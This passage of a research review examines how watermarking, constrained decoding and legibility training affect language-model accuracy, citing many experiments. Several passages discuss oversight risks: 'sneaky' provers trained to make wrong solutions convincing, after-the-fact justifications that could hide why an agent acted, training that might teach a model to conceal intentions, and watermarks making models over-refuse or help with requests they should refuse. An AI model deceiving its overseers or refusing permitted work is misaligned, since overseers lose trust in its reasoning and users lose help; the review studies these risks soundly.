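Factual writing is harder to classify, because a sentence can allow many wordings but only one correct name or date. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) groups factual question-answering with code as tasks where watermarking remains difficult. The model may also be unsure of the fact. If it assigns 50% probability to the right year and 30% to a wrong one, the entropy is high and the watermark can influence the choice, but only one year is correct.

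Watermarks can also affect refusals. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* tested Gumbel sampling and a green list on four models trained to be helpful and safe. Some models became more willing to help with requests they should have refused, while others became overcautious and less helpful. Generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one a separate scoring model rated highest restored the original scores or improved on them. This multiplies the computation needed for generation by the number of answers, and part of the improvement probably comes from having several answers to choose from, which would also help a model without a watermark.

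None of the accuracy experiments described here used a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. Watermarking could affect these models more or less than the ones tested, because a long chain leaves more places for the watermark to introduce an error but also more chances for the model to correct it.

### Skipping near-certain tokens

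Selective watermarking protects predictable text by leaving it unmarked. A program measures the entropy before each token and adds the green-list bonus only when the entropy is above a threshold. Wang and colleagues describe the best-known version, SWEET, which other researchers designed for computer code. Its detector applies the same threshold and counts only the tokens that were eligible for the bonus.

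Ignoring the nearly certain tokens can make detection easier. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half of them nearly certain, and half the vocabulary is green at each step. About half of the nearly certain tokens will be green whatever the watermark does, which gives 50 green tokens. If the watermark makes 75 of the remaining 100 green, a detector that counts every token finds 125 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. That is 3.5 standard deviations above chance, short of the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used. A detector that counts only the uncertain tokens finds 75 green tokens, compared with 50 expected by chance, which is 5 standard deviations above.

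The advantage disappears when too few tokens qualify. With the same 75% green share but only 40 eligible tokens, the score is 3.2 standard deviations, and the detector misses the text. Reaching the detection threshold would take 64 eligible tokens, which a short function or a one-line answer may not contain. Raising the entropy threshold protects more of the text but makes this problem worse, because fewer tokens qualify.

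A selective detector also needs more information. An ordinary green-list detector needs only the text and the seeding rule, while SWEET's has to run a language model over the text to recompute the entropy at every step. The entropy also depends on the prompt, which the detector often won't have. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and Wang and colleagues note that SWEET's designers did this through extensive searches over sample data.

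Wang and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a small neural network trained to balance detection against text quality. Its inputs are the entropy, the meaning of the preceding text and the share of tokens marked so far. It learned to mark adjectives and adverbs more often and mostly to avoid prepositions, conjunctions, punctuation and symbols. On the model OPT-6.7B, text marked this way had a perplexity of 13.6, compared with 17.9 for SWEET and 20.5 for an ordinary green list. At a detection threshold that flagged 2% of unmarked texts, the detector caught every text marked by the network or by SWEET. However, the test used news articles, which contain many uncertain tokens, and didn't measure the articles' accuracy.

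Entropy does not reliably show which tokens state facts. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* measured the entropy of four types of factual tokens and found many above SWEET's threshold of 0.695. SWEET would watermark those tokens, so it could still introduce factual errors. This fits the example of the uncertain year, where a selective scheme allows changes at the point where the model most needs protection.

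*Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* raises a broader objection to watermarking token by token. A programmer can often solve a problem with either a loop or a recursive function, but once the first few tokens settle that choice, most of the rest follow. A token-level watermark can use only the few points where the model is still uncertain. The paper proposes watermarking whole sequences instead, which uses the choice between complete answers.

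### Comparing schemes at equal detectability

Any watermark can look harmless if it is weak enough. A fair comparison of harm therefore first adjusts each scheme until its detector catches the same share of marked texts at the same false-alarm rate. Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B-Base allow some comparisons of this kind, using 200-token continuations of news articles and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

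| Scheme | Marked texts detected | Perplexity | Repeated three-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | n/a | 4.92 | 4% |
| Green list, weaker setting | 96.4% | 5.51 | 4% |
| Green list, stronger setting | 99.8% | 6.65 | 4% |
| Gumbel sampling | 98.0% | 4.89 | 18% |
| SynthID | 98.6% | 5.05 | 4% |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 4% |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 3% |

The weaker green list and MarkTune were equally detectable, but the green list raised perplexity by 12% and MarkTune by only 2%. A stronger green list caught another 3.4% of texts but raised perplexity by 35%. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, and Gumbel sampling had similar detection rates, but SynthID's text was no more repetitive than the unmarked model's. MarkTune was much more detectable than GaussMark and still more accurate on programming tasks.

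Bakshi and colleagues also compared detection across schemes matched by perplexity. At a perplexity of about 13.3 on Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp's detector caught at least 99.9% of texts. An earlier scheme called Unremovable reached about 87%, while GaussMark and a distilled green list reached only 45% to 55%. Both sets of results are limited by their use of perplexity to measure harm. A more useful experiment would measure accuracy and detection on the same answers, particularly for mathematics and code.

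A better detector can improve the trade-off without changing the text. The usual green-list detector counts green tokens, but Bakshi and colleagues also tried one that compares how likely the text is under the marked and unmarked versions of the model. With an ordinary green list and prompts from Wikipedia, this raised the detection rate from about 91% to over 99%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A developer could therefore weaken the watermark and reduce the harm, though checking each text would require running a model.

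Other schemes use more computation when generating text. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model took 0.054 seconds per token without a watermark, 0.118 with the green list and 0.642 with DenMark. DenMark's smaller loss of accuracy came with generation about 12 times slower than normal. Its main purpose is to remain detectable after rewording, so a developer who didn't need that would be using the extra computation for a feature they didn't need.

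Nearly all these measurements come from researchers testing schemes they designed themselves, and the settings they choose can considerably affect how rival schemes perform. Zhao and colleagues detected a distilled green list in 58% of texts from Llama-2-7B. Bakshi and colleagues detected one in 99%, using the same model, source of news text, text length and false-alarm rate. Differences in watermark strength could explain this without a mistake by either group, but reading only one of the papers would give a misleading impression of the method.

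The green list for diffusion models has a similar history. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, who designed it, reported in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) that they detected more than 99% of marked texts with "negligible quality degradation". A year later, Ma and colleagues measured the 7.6-point average loss in accuracy. The results need not conflict, since text can stay fluent while its answers get worse, and the two groups may have used different watermark strengths. But Ma and colleagues were promoting a competing scheme, so their figure also needs independent confirmation.

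The models are small by current standards. Those in the accuracy tests with published figures have about 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues' OPT-6.7B and GPT-J-6B date from 2022 and 2021. Larger models may lose less accuracy because they more often give the right token a probability near 100%. In the previous section's example of a 100-token program, a green list cut the chance of an error-free run from 37% to about 3% when the model gave each correct token a 99% probability. At 99.99%, the chance would fall from 99% to about 96%. The watermark would also be even harder to detect in that case, so a developer might strengthen it and lose some of the accuracy that the larger model had preserved.

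## Experiments on required formats and constrained decoding

Most experiments on watermarks find some loss, though the amount varies. With required formats, even the direction of the effect varies. Some researchers found that formats make models reason much worse, while others found that enforcing a format improves the answers.

### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five language models the same tasks under increasingly strict format rules. The models answered in ordinary prose, answered in prose and then converted the answer to the required format, followed an instruction to write JSON, XML or YAML (notations for labeled data), or used "JSON mode", a provider's setting meant to ensure valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, scores mostly fell as the rules got stricter. Llama 3 8B solved 75% of GSM8K's math word problems in prose, 65% when instructed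 to use JSON, and 49% when the instruction also specified the fields. On tasks that only required choosing a category, scores in JSON mode were often as high as in prose or higher.

Some of the largest losses had mundane causes. In Last Letter, the model joins the final letters of four names. GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly at this in JSON mode because it put the answer field before the reasoning field in every response, so it answered before writing out its reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% on GSM8K when the prompt specified JSON fields, but Tam and colleagues list 60% of its JSON responses there as unreadable, which could account for nearly all of the loss. Llama 3 8B's loss on Last Letter is harder to explain. It scored 38 points lower in JSON than in prose, though only 0.15% of its JSON responses were unreadable.

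In November 2024, .txt, the company behind the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply by Kurt, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt objected that the prose and JSON runs had used different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt told the model to use a tool without describing it, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Kurt rewrote the prompts and reran three tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured output scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter, and 44% against 41% on a task about tracking shuffled objects.

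Kurt was right about the prompts, but these results don't show that formats are harmless. Last Letter had 150 questions, so the 4-point gain is six answers. Both runs behind that gain asked for JSON, so comparing them measures the effect of the decoder, not the effect of asking for JSON. The decoder also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which rules out many wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones. A company that makes constrained-decoding software also has an obvious interest in the outcome.

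### Splitting the loss between prompt and decoder

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four commercial ones on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing. Each model answered freely and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without a mask that blocked invalid tokens.

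The experiments on open-weight models included 144 comparisons with free-form answers, covering six models, three reasoning tasks, four formats and two decoder settings. Of these, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Losses were most common in mathematics (40 of 48 comparisons) and logic puzzles (26 of 48). Only 6 of the 48 science comparisons showed a significant loss, but the science benchmark, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions, while the other two benchmarks had 500 each, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss in science.

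Instructing models to use a format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and turning on the mask under the same prompt lowered them by a further 1.6. Lee and colleagues also tested each of the 72 combinations of model, task and format for significance. The prompt alone had a significant effect in 36 of them, and adding the mask produced a significant effect in only 3 of the others.

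The averages differ a lot between models. The figures below also average over several versions of each prompt, so they don't match the 3.9 and 1.6 exactly.

| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change with format instruction | Change with instruction and mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
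| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The instruction did not reduce the average performance of the three newest commercial models, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved on the logic puzzles. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles where only the structured answer was right, and found that most of the free-form failures were real reasoning errors. Having to fill in a template apparently made these models work through the clues more carefully. The companies don't publish how they trained the models, so outsiders can't tell whether practice with structured output or general ability explains why the instruction didn't hurt average performance.

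Part of the harm may come from changes in answer length. In the open-weight experiments, 71% of structured answers were shorter than the free-form answers to the same questions, and the median change was a reduction of 162 tokens. When a model answered a question correctly in free form, it got the same question wrong with a format about a quarter of the time. That share exceeded 40% where the format shortened or lengthened the answer most. The pattern was nearly the same with and without the mask, which again suggests that the prompt is responsible. Some of these reversals are noise from random sampling. A very short or very long answer may also be a symptom of the model's difficulty with a question rather than the cause of the error.

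Required formats harmed writing more than reasoning. Requiring LaTeX lowered the judged quality of the text by 5 to 16 points across five models, one of them commercial, and removing the markup before judging made little difference.

### When the decoder does the damage

With the XML mask on, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, from 89% to about 30%. The model wrote placeholders in the answer field, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra, and then stopped. The older GPT-5 nano scored 87% with the same prompt and mask. The JSON mask did not lower GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it on constrained JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

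*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributed most of the accuracy loss to the decoder, even for JSON. Across three models, asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate) and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues' split of the loss between prompt and decoder is an average over their models, so it may not hold for another one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends comparing constrained and unconstrained accuracy on the intended model before enforcing a format.

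The proof that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer assumes the reasoning is fixed, so it is consistent with losses like these. In Lee and colleagues' single-pass runs, the mask also covered the reasoning, and a grammar can forbid ordinary reasoning steps. Their XML grammar did not allow < and > inside the reasoning, so a model couldn't write an inequality in the usual notation. In mathematics, the XML mask lowered the scores of five of the six open-weight models by a further 4 to 8 points. The missing symbols can't fully explain these losses, because the JSON mask had no such rule and lowered the scores of four of those models by similar amounts.

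A model's familiarity with the format probably matters more. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) credits Reddy and colleagues with showing that the distortion from masking depends on how much probability the model had already placed on permitted tokens. A mask hardly changes the output if the model would have followed the format anyway, but it can change a great deal if the model was about to write something else.

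### Long templates and short token budgets

Besides setting a format, a detailed template may tell the model to restate the problem, list the known values, describe an approach and check each step, and any of these instructions could affect the answer. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, controlled for this with a prose prompt that asked for the same content as a long JSON template. The test used 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, and the scores are averages over three runs.

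| Model | Short prompt, free-form | Detailed prompt, prose | Detailed prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet, the larger of the two Claude models, lost no accuracy. Haiku lost 36 points, 8 from the extra content and 28 from the JSON. But the experiment limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit that limit. Of 49 responses that were cut off, 45 were wrong. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192 tokens, Haiku's JSON score rose to 84.0%, less than 5 points below its free-form score and above its score with the detailed prose prompt. So most of the 36-point loss came from a token limit that an operator could have raised. The developer would then pay for longer responses instead of losing accuracy.

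By contrast, none of GPT-4o-mini's JSON responses hit the limit, and quadrupling the limit only raised its score from 34% to 36%. Something about working inside the template made it worse at the mathematics.

Accuracy depended heavily on the length of the template. Fan also tried a light version with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. With it, Haiku scored 90%, GPT-4o 59% and GPT-4o-mini 58%, all about the same as or better than in free form. The full template added fields for units, pitfalls, alternative methods and sanity checks, and its instructions ran to 1,774 characters. With it, the same models scored 55%, 42% and 36%. An auditor who needs only a machine-readable answer and a readable explanation can apparently get both with almost no loss of accuracy.

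A template can also be too short. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 17% when the template had a single field for the answer, which fits the theory in *CRANE* about formats that leave no room for reasoning. The other three models kept most or all of their accuracy, perhaps because they wrote out their working anyway. Fan's grader would have accepted that, since it fell back on the last number in the response. GPT-4o-mini did worst when the software forced it to submit its answer through a function call. It wrote no reasoning and solved 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free form. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so in 8 of 100 cases and solved 57%.

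### The spare-capacity explanation

Fan argues that filling in a template and solving a problem draw on the same limited capacity, so a model with capacity to spare can do both, while a model near its limits drops reasoning steps to complete the template. Two results support this. Across four models and four harder benchmarks, requiring JSON hurt accuracy more when the model's free-form accuracy on other benchmarks was lower, a statistically significant relationship. On easy GSM8K problems, where every model scored at least 90% in free form, JSON changed no score by more than 4 points.

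However, "capacity" covers at least two things here. Haiku and Sonnet were equally accurate in free form, so accuracy doesn't explain why only Haiku collapsed. Fan points instead to the length of their answers. On problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. This accounts well for Haiku running out of tokens, but that limit comes from the token budget. Only GPT-4o-mini's loss clearly requires a further limit inside the model, which Fan couldn't look for because the models were closed.

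Sonnet's apparent immunity is also less reliable than the table suggests. When Fan later repeated the full-template test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in an earlier batch. Its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model. If so, a customer could lose 30 points without changing anything.

For stronger models, the evidence is suggestive at best. On 133 AIME mathematics competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON, a loss of 5.3 points. It lost ten problems and gained three, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The loss on GPQA Diamond was 4.0 points, also not significant. Pooling the two benchmarks gives a significant result, but Fan labels that analysis exploratory and post hoc. Fan interprets the losses as a sign that even frontier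 models do worse near the limit of their ability, but a model that solves 96% of a benchmark isn't obviously near that limit, and Fan's own rule of thumb calls structured output safe above 90%. Problems on which Opus scored 50% to 70% would be a better test, but Fan says no public mathematics benchmark provides them.

### Identical prompts, with and without the mask

Nguyen and colleagues tested only the effect of the mask, keeping everything else the same. They gave ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters GSM8K problems, Last Letter puzzles and an extended version of those puzzles with eight names. With identical prompts, constrained decoding performed at least as well as unconstrained decoding in every reported comparison on these tasks.

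Some of the gains were very large because Nguyen and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong. With the mask, Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 87% on GSM8K in JSON. Only 0.2% of its unmasked responses were readable, so the gain almost certainly came from readable output rather than better arithmetic. The scoring also rejected valid JSON that some models had wrapped in code block markup, though many real programs would have accepted it.

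Masks that restrict the content of the answer can improve accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 54% of the Last Letter puzzles when it reasoned freely and then gave a JSON answer. Enforcing the JSON format with a mask did not raise the score, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71%. In one case, a model correctly worked out the letters o, y, a and a, but wrote "oya" as its answer. With the four-letter mask, it wrote "oyaa".

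Accuracy fell, however, when the mask ruled out the natural answer. In a small experiment on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask banned both words and allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy dropped by 6 to 9 points on four small models. The paper presents this as promising for filtering prohibited content, since accuracy stayed fairly high, but the drop is considerable for a very easy task in which only two words were changed.

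The experiments also show that a required format can lower accuracy, an effect the main comparison leaves out. With the masks on in both cases, nine models averaged 81% on GSM8K when they reasoned inside a JSON field and 85% when they reasoned in prose and gave only the answer in JSON. The difference ranged from zero for Gemma 2 9B to 12 points for Qwen3-1.7B. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 2% when reasoning inside JSON and 71% when reasoning in prose, while Qwen3-8B did 3 points better inside JSON.

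### Why the experiments disagree

Nguyen and colleagues found that the mask helps, while Lee and colleagues found that it lowers scores by 1.6 points, but much of the difference comes from how they scored answers. Lee and colleagues' mask raised the share of validly formatted answers from 56% to 92%, but their lenient scoring did not reward valid formatting. Under Nguyen and colleagues' stricter rule, the same runs would probably have shown a large benefit. Nguyen and colleagues also mostly had the models take the top token at each step, so the mask changed the choice only when that token was invalid. Lee and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where masking changes the odds whenever any invalid token has some probability.

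The experiments agree more than their titles suggest about whether a required format lowers accuracy. Small models lose accuracy when they have to reason inside a template, and they lose more if the template is long or the token limit is tight. Newer commercial models lose little or no accuracy on the same kind of task, except for failures with particular decoders.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used causal inference in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* and reached a more skeptical conclusion. They varied the format and the wording of the instructions separately to test whether either affected GPT-4o's answers on eight tasks. The format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

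Yuan and colleagues tested three formats on eight tasks, which makes 24 comparisons, and counted each one twice, at significance thresholds of 5% and 10%. At the 5% threshold, two of the 24 differences were significant. JSON lowered accuracy on shuffled objects from 99% to 97%, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94% to 98%. With 24 tests, we would expect about one such result by chance, so the data are consistent with no effect.

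The results are also consistent with a moderate format effect. GPT-4o scored 94% or more in plain text on three of the eight tasks, which left little room to show the benefit of a better format or the strain of a worse one. On a benchmark about computer operations, switching to JSON raised its score from 25% to 33%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the test there could not have detected a loss of several points. Smaller models showed a format effect in 7 of 24 scenarios. The reasoning model o3, which reasons before it writes its visible answer, was consistently unaffected. Reasoning before answering is also the most effective remedy found so far for format effects.

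### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating the reasoning from the format. In the first, the model answers in free form, and a second pass converts the answer to the required format. Compared with answering in the format directly, this significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of open-weight model, task and format, worsened them for 2, and added 6.8 points on average. In the second, the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before it writes the formatted answer. This improved results for 43 combinations, worsened them for 11, and added 9.2 points on average.

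These average gains are larger than the format tax, so the remedies must be doing more than undoing it. After the second pass, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher on GPQA Diamond than it had in free form. The extra call seems to give a model another chance to answer the question, or at least to state its answer clearly. On writing tasks, the second pass recovered only part of the lost quality, and thinking first didn't help.

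Fan tested a cheaper version in which the model reasons and then formats within a single response. It recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. However, the JSON in this test was much shorter than the full template, which confounds the result. Haiku scored 86% with a template of about the same size and no free reasoning beforehand, against 82% when it reasoned first, so the shorter template could explain its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47% with that template and 57% when it reasoned first, so for that model the reasoning does seem to help.

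Nguyen and colleagues' preferred method also needs only one response. The model writes freely until it produces the token that would normally end its answer. The software then switches on the mask, and the model writes its answer in JSON. This step added fewer than 15 tokens in their tests, but free reasoning tends to run longer than reasoning inside JSON. With this method, Qwen3.5-4B scored about one point higher on GSM8K than when it reasoned inside JSON, but it used about 281 tokens per problem instead of 164.

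A model that reasons freely and then puts its answer in the required format can therefore produce answers that software can read, with almost no loss of accuracy. But an overseer might have wanted the format to govern the reasoning too. For example, a template for medical advice might require the model to list a drug's risks before recommending it. If the model fills in the template after settling on a recommendation, the list of risks no longer shapes the decision, and it may not show what did. Accuracy recovers because the format applies only to the final answer, which makes that answer easy to audit but leaves the reasoning unrestricted.

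The overseer can still log and read the free reasoning, unless the provider hides it, as some do with scratchpads. A second model could also rewrite the reasoning so that it is easier to check, as in work on training models to translate solutions. Either way, somebody has to compare the reasoning with the record. In the "oyaa" example, the mask happened to make the answer match the reasoning, but an auditor who saw only the final field would not have known that the two had differed.

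A mask can also make wrong answers harder to spot. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that the method eliminates structural failures but leaves errors of meaning, to a degree that depends on the model's size. When a response fails to parse, the overseer knows something went wrong, but a wrong answer in a valid format gives no such warning. *Repair, Not Improvement* cites a recommendation by Jaideep Ray that researchers report the rate of valid but wrong answers separately from accuracy and validity. That rate is probably the most important of the three for anyone using formats for oversight.

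## Experiments on keeping reasoning legible

If only the final answer is restricted to a format, an overseer still has to read the model's unrestricted reasoning, which may be hard to follow. Researchers have tried to keep reasoning readable by training models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check, and by restricting the reasoning to one language. The measured effects on accuracy range from a loss of 35 percentage points to more than a doubling.

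### Training a model to be checkable

Training a model only on whether its final answers are right does not reward it for writing clearly. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family this way on grade-school math problems. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and became largely unintelligible. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a much milder effect. Training for correctness alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while training for faithful reasoning raised it by an average of 1.5 points.

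Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between a large "prover" model, which writes solutions, and a small "verifier" model, which scores how convincing they are. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth as much computation as the prover. The two models trained on separate halves of the problems.

At the start of each round, the researchers collected solutions from earlier provers, half of them correct, and trained a new verifier to score the correct ones higher. They then trained the prover by reinforcement learning, with a prompt randomly assigning it one of two roles. The "helpful" role earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did. The next verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to keep its solutions convincing under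 closer checking.

Training with the game left the prover less accurate than training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% with correctness training alone, so the legible model made twice as many errors. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap a legibility tax.

To measure the benefit that came with the legibility tax, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 people up to 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. The judges were slower and less accurate on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness than on solutions from the starting model. With the game, they were faster and more accurate on solutions from each successive round. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's,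 and many more of them were right. This surprised the researchers, because the training had used only the small verifier, not people, to judge solutions. People also had more trouble spotting errors in the later sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a flawed pilot in which ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

The tax also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable and produced weak provers. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy stayed high but the solutions remained hard to read.

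The 20-point gap probably overstates how much accuracy a model must lose to be legible. The reward favored convincing solutions over correct ones. A correct solution with a below-average score from the verifier received −1, while a wrong solution that scored 0.3 above average received −0.3. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse and they didn't show the results to human judges. One network also played both prover roles, which may be why its accuracy in the helpful role fell toward the end of each round.

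A more basic problem is that the model's solution was also its working, so any pressure to write clearly was pressure on how it reasoned. A current reasoning model writes its working and its answer separately, so a developer can ask for a legible answer without putting pressure on the working. The experiment is therefore mainly of historical interest. It also used one set of easy problems and models from before long chains of thought became widespread.

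### Translating a finished solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the original reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into a well-written proof. Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a "solver", based on Llama-2-7b-chat, by rewarding only correct answers, and then froze it. A "translator", also based on Llama-2-7b-chat, rewrote each solution and was rewarded for keeping the solver's answer and convincing a smaller verifier. A sneaky version of the translator received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

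| System | Accuracy on 1,024 math problems |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The accuracy in the third row is almost entirely a result of the design. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it couldn't have scored much below 57%. A program that wrote gibberish and then copied the answer would have done just as well. To establish that the legibility tax is gone, Kim and Lee would also have to show that the translations are easy to check, and their evidence for this is weak. The sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test the translations on people.

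The 35-point gap between the translator and the ordinary game is also hard to interpret, because the translator starts from a full worked solution, while the prover in the ordinary game has to write its checkable proof straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the gap. That explanation is plausible, since letting the model reason first recovered most of the lost accuracy in the experiments on formats. A fairer comparison would let the prover reason freely before writing its proof.

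Kim and Lee show that a developer can add a checkable version of an answer without making the answer worse. Doing so requires more computation, because a second model has to read the solution and write another one of up to 2,048 tokens.

The translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, even if the steps in between are entirely new. If the solver guessed, or recognized the problem from its training data, the translator could still write a clean derivation. This hardly matters for a mathematical result, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. But an overseer who wants to know why an AI agent deleted a log file needs the original reasoning, because a justification written afterwards could hide the motive. Kirchner and colleagues make a similar distinction between legibility,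 which lets a reader check a solution, and explainability, which concerns how the model arrived at it.

The translator may also make wrong answers persuasive. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and in nearly all of those cases the translator argued for the same wrong answer. In the mathematical version of the game, the translator's reward rises with the verifier's score even when the answer is wrong, so only the verifier protects against persuasive errors. In training, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that a very convincing defense of a wrong answer received a lower reward than a barely convincing one.

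Translation does have an advantage for oversight. Kirchner and colleagues feared that training the chain of thought itself to be legible could teach a model to hide its intentions. With a translator, the chain of thought doesn't need that training, and an overseer who keeps both texts can read the translation to check the answer and the original to look for motives.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

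Reasoning models sometimes switch languages partway through a problem, which makes their reasoning harder to read. The Chinese company DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language when it trained its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language consistency stable during training, whereas it declined steadily without the reward. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable output.

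Other researchers have often cited this result as a sign that mixing languages helps models reason, but a slight drop on one kind of benchmark is weak evidence for that. Later experiments tested the idea more directly.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed English and Chinese in 77% of its responses to Chinese versions of the MATH500 problems. They masked all English words during sampling but left mathematical notation alone. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop that would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Only about 4% of the model's tokens had been in the other language, so either those tokens mattered or the masking itself must have lowered accuracy.

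Some evidence suggests the English words were useful. The model often switched to English for technical terms, such as "undefined", which is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while its Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mask itself may lower performance. A model trained to reason in Chinese might lose less.

On fill-in-the-blank problems from China's college entrance exam, the model did better reasoning only in Chinese than in its usual mixture of Chinese and English. Li and colleagues suggest that it knew this kind of problem better in Chinese but kept switching to English out of habit. They then trained a small network to predict whether each switch would help, and used it to block or force switches. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average on MATH500 and 2.9 on the exam problems, though the gains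 varied a lot between random splits of the data. On the exam problems, two thirds of the interventions favored English. Some mixing therefore seems to help even where the model's usual mixing lowers accuracy, and an overseer who reads both languages would have little reason to forbid it.

Restricting the script a model reasons in can also raise its accuracy. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. They masked all but one script during the reasoning, then let the model write its answer freely. On Hindi puzzles, forcing Latin script raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115%. Latin or Chinese script also raised accuracy on Arabic and Japanese puzzles, and for all three languages the native script gave the lowest accuracy.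 On English, French and Chinese puzzles, forcing the native script made little difference, but accuracy fell when the models had to use Chinese script for English and French puzzles or Latin script for Chinese ones.

Requiring the model to reason in English improves accuracy in Hindi, but it is of little use to a Hindi-speaking reader, who may not be able to follow the reasoning. The same rule would give an English-speaking auditor more readable reasoning and better answers.

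Single-language rules probably matter most on hard problems. Wang and colleagues found that language mixing generally increased with difficulty. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that as problems got harder, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model kept to English and Chinese but strayed more often from Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili and Telugu. Testing a rule only on easy questions could therefore underestimate the burden it places on a model.

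### Reasoning in the user's language

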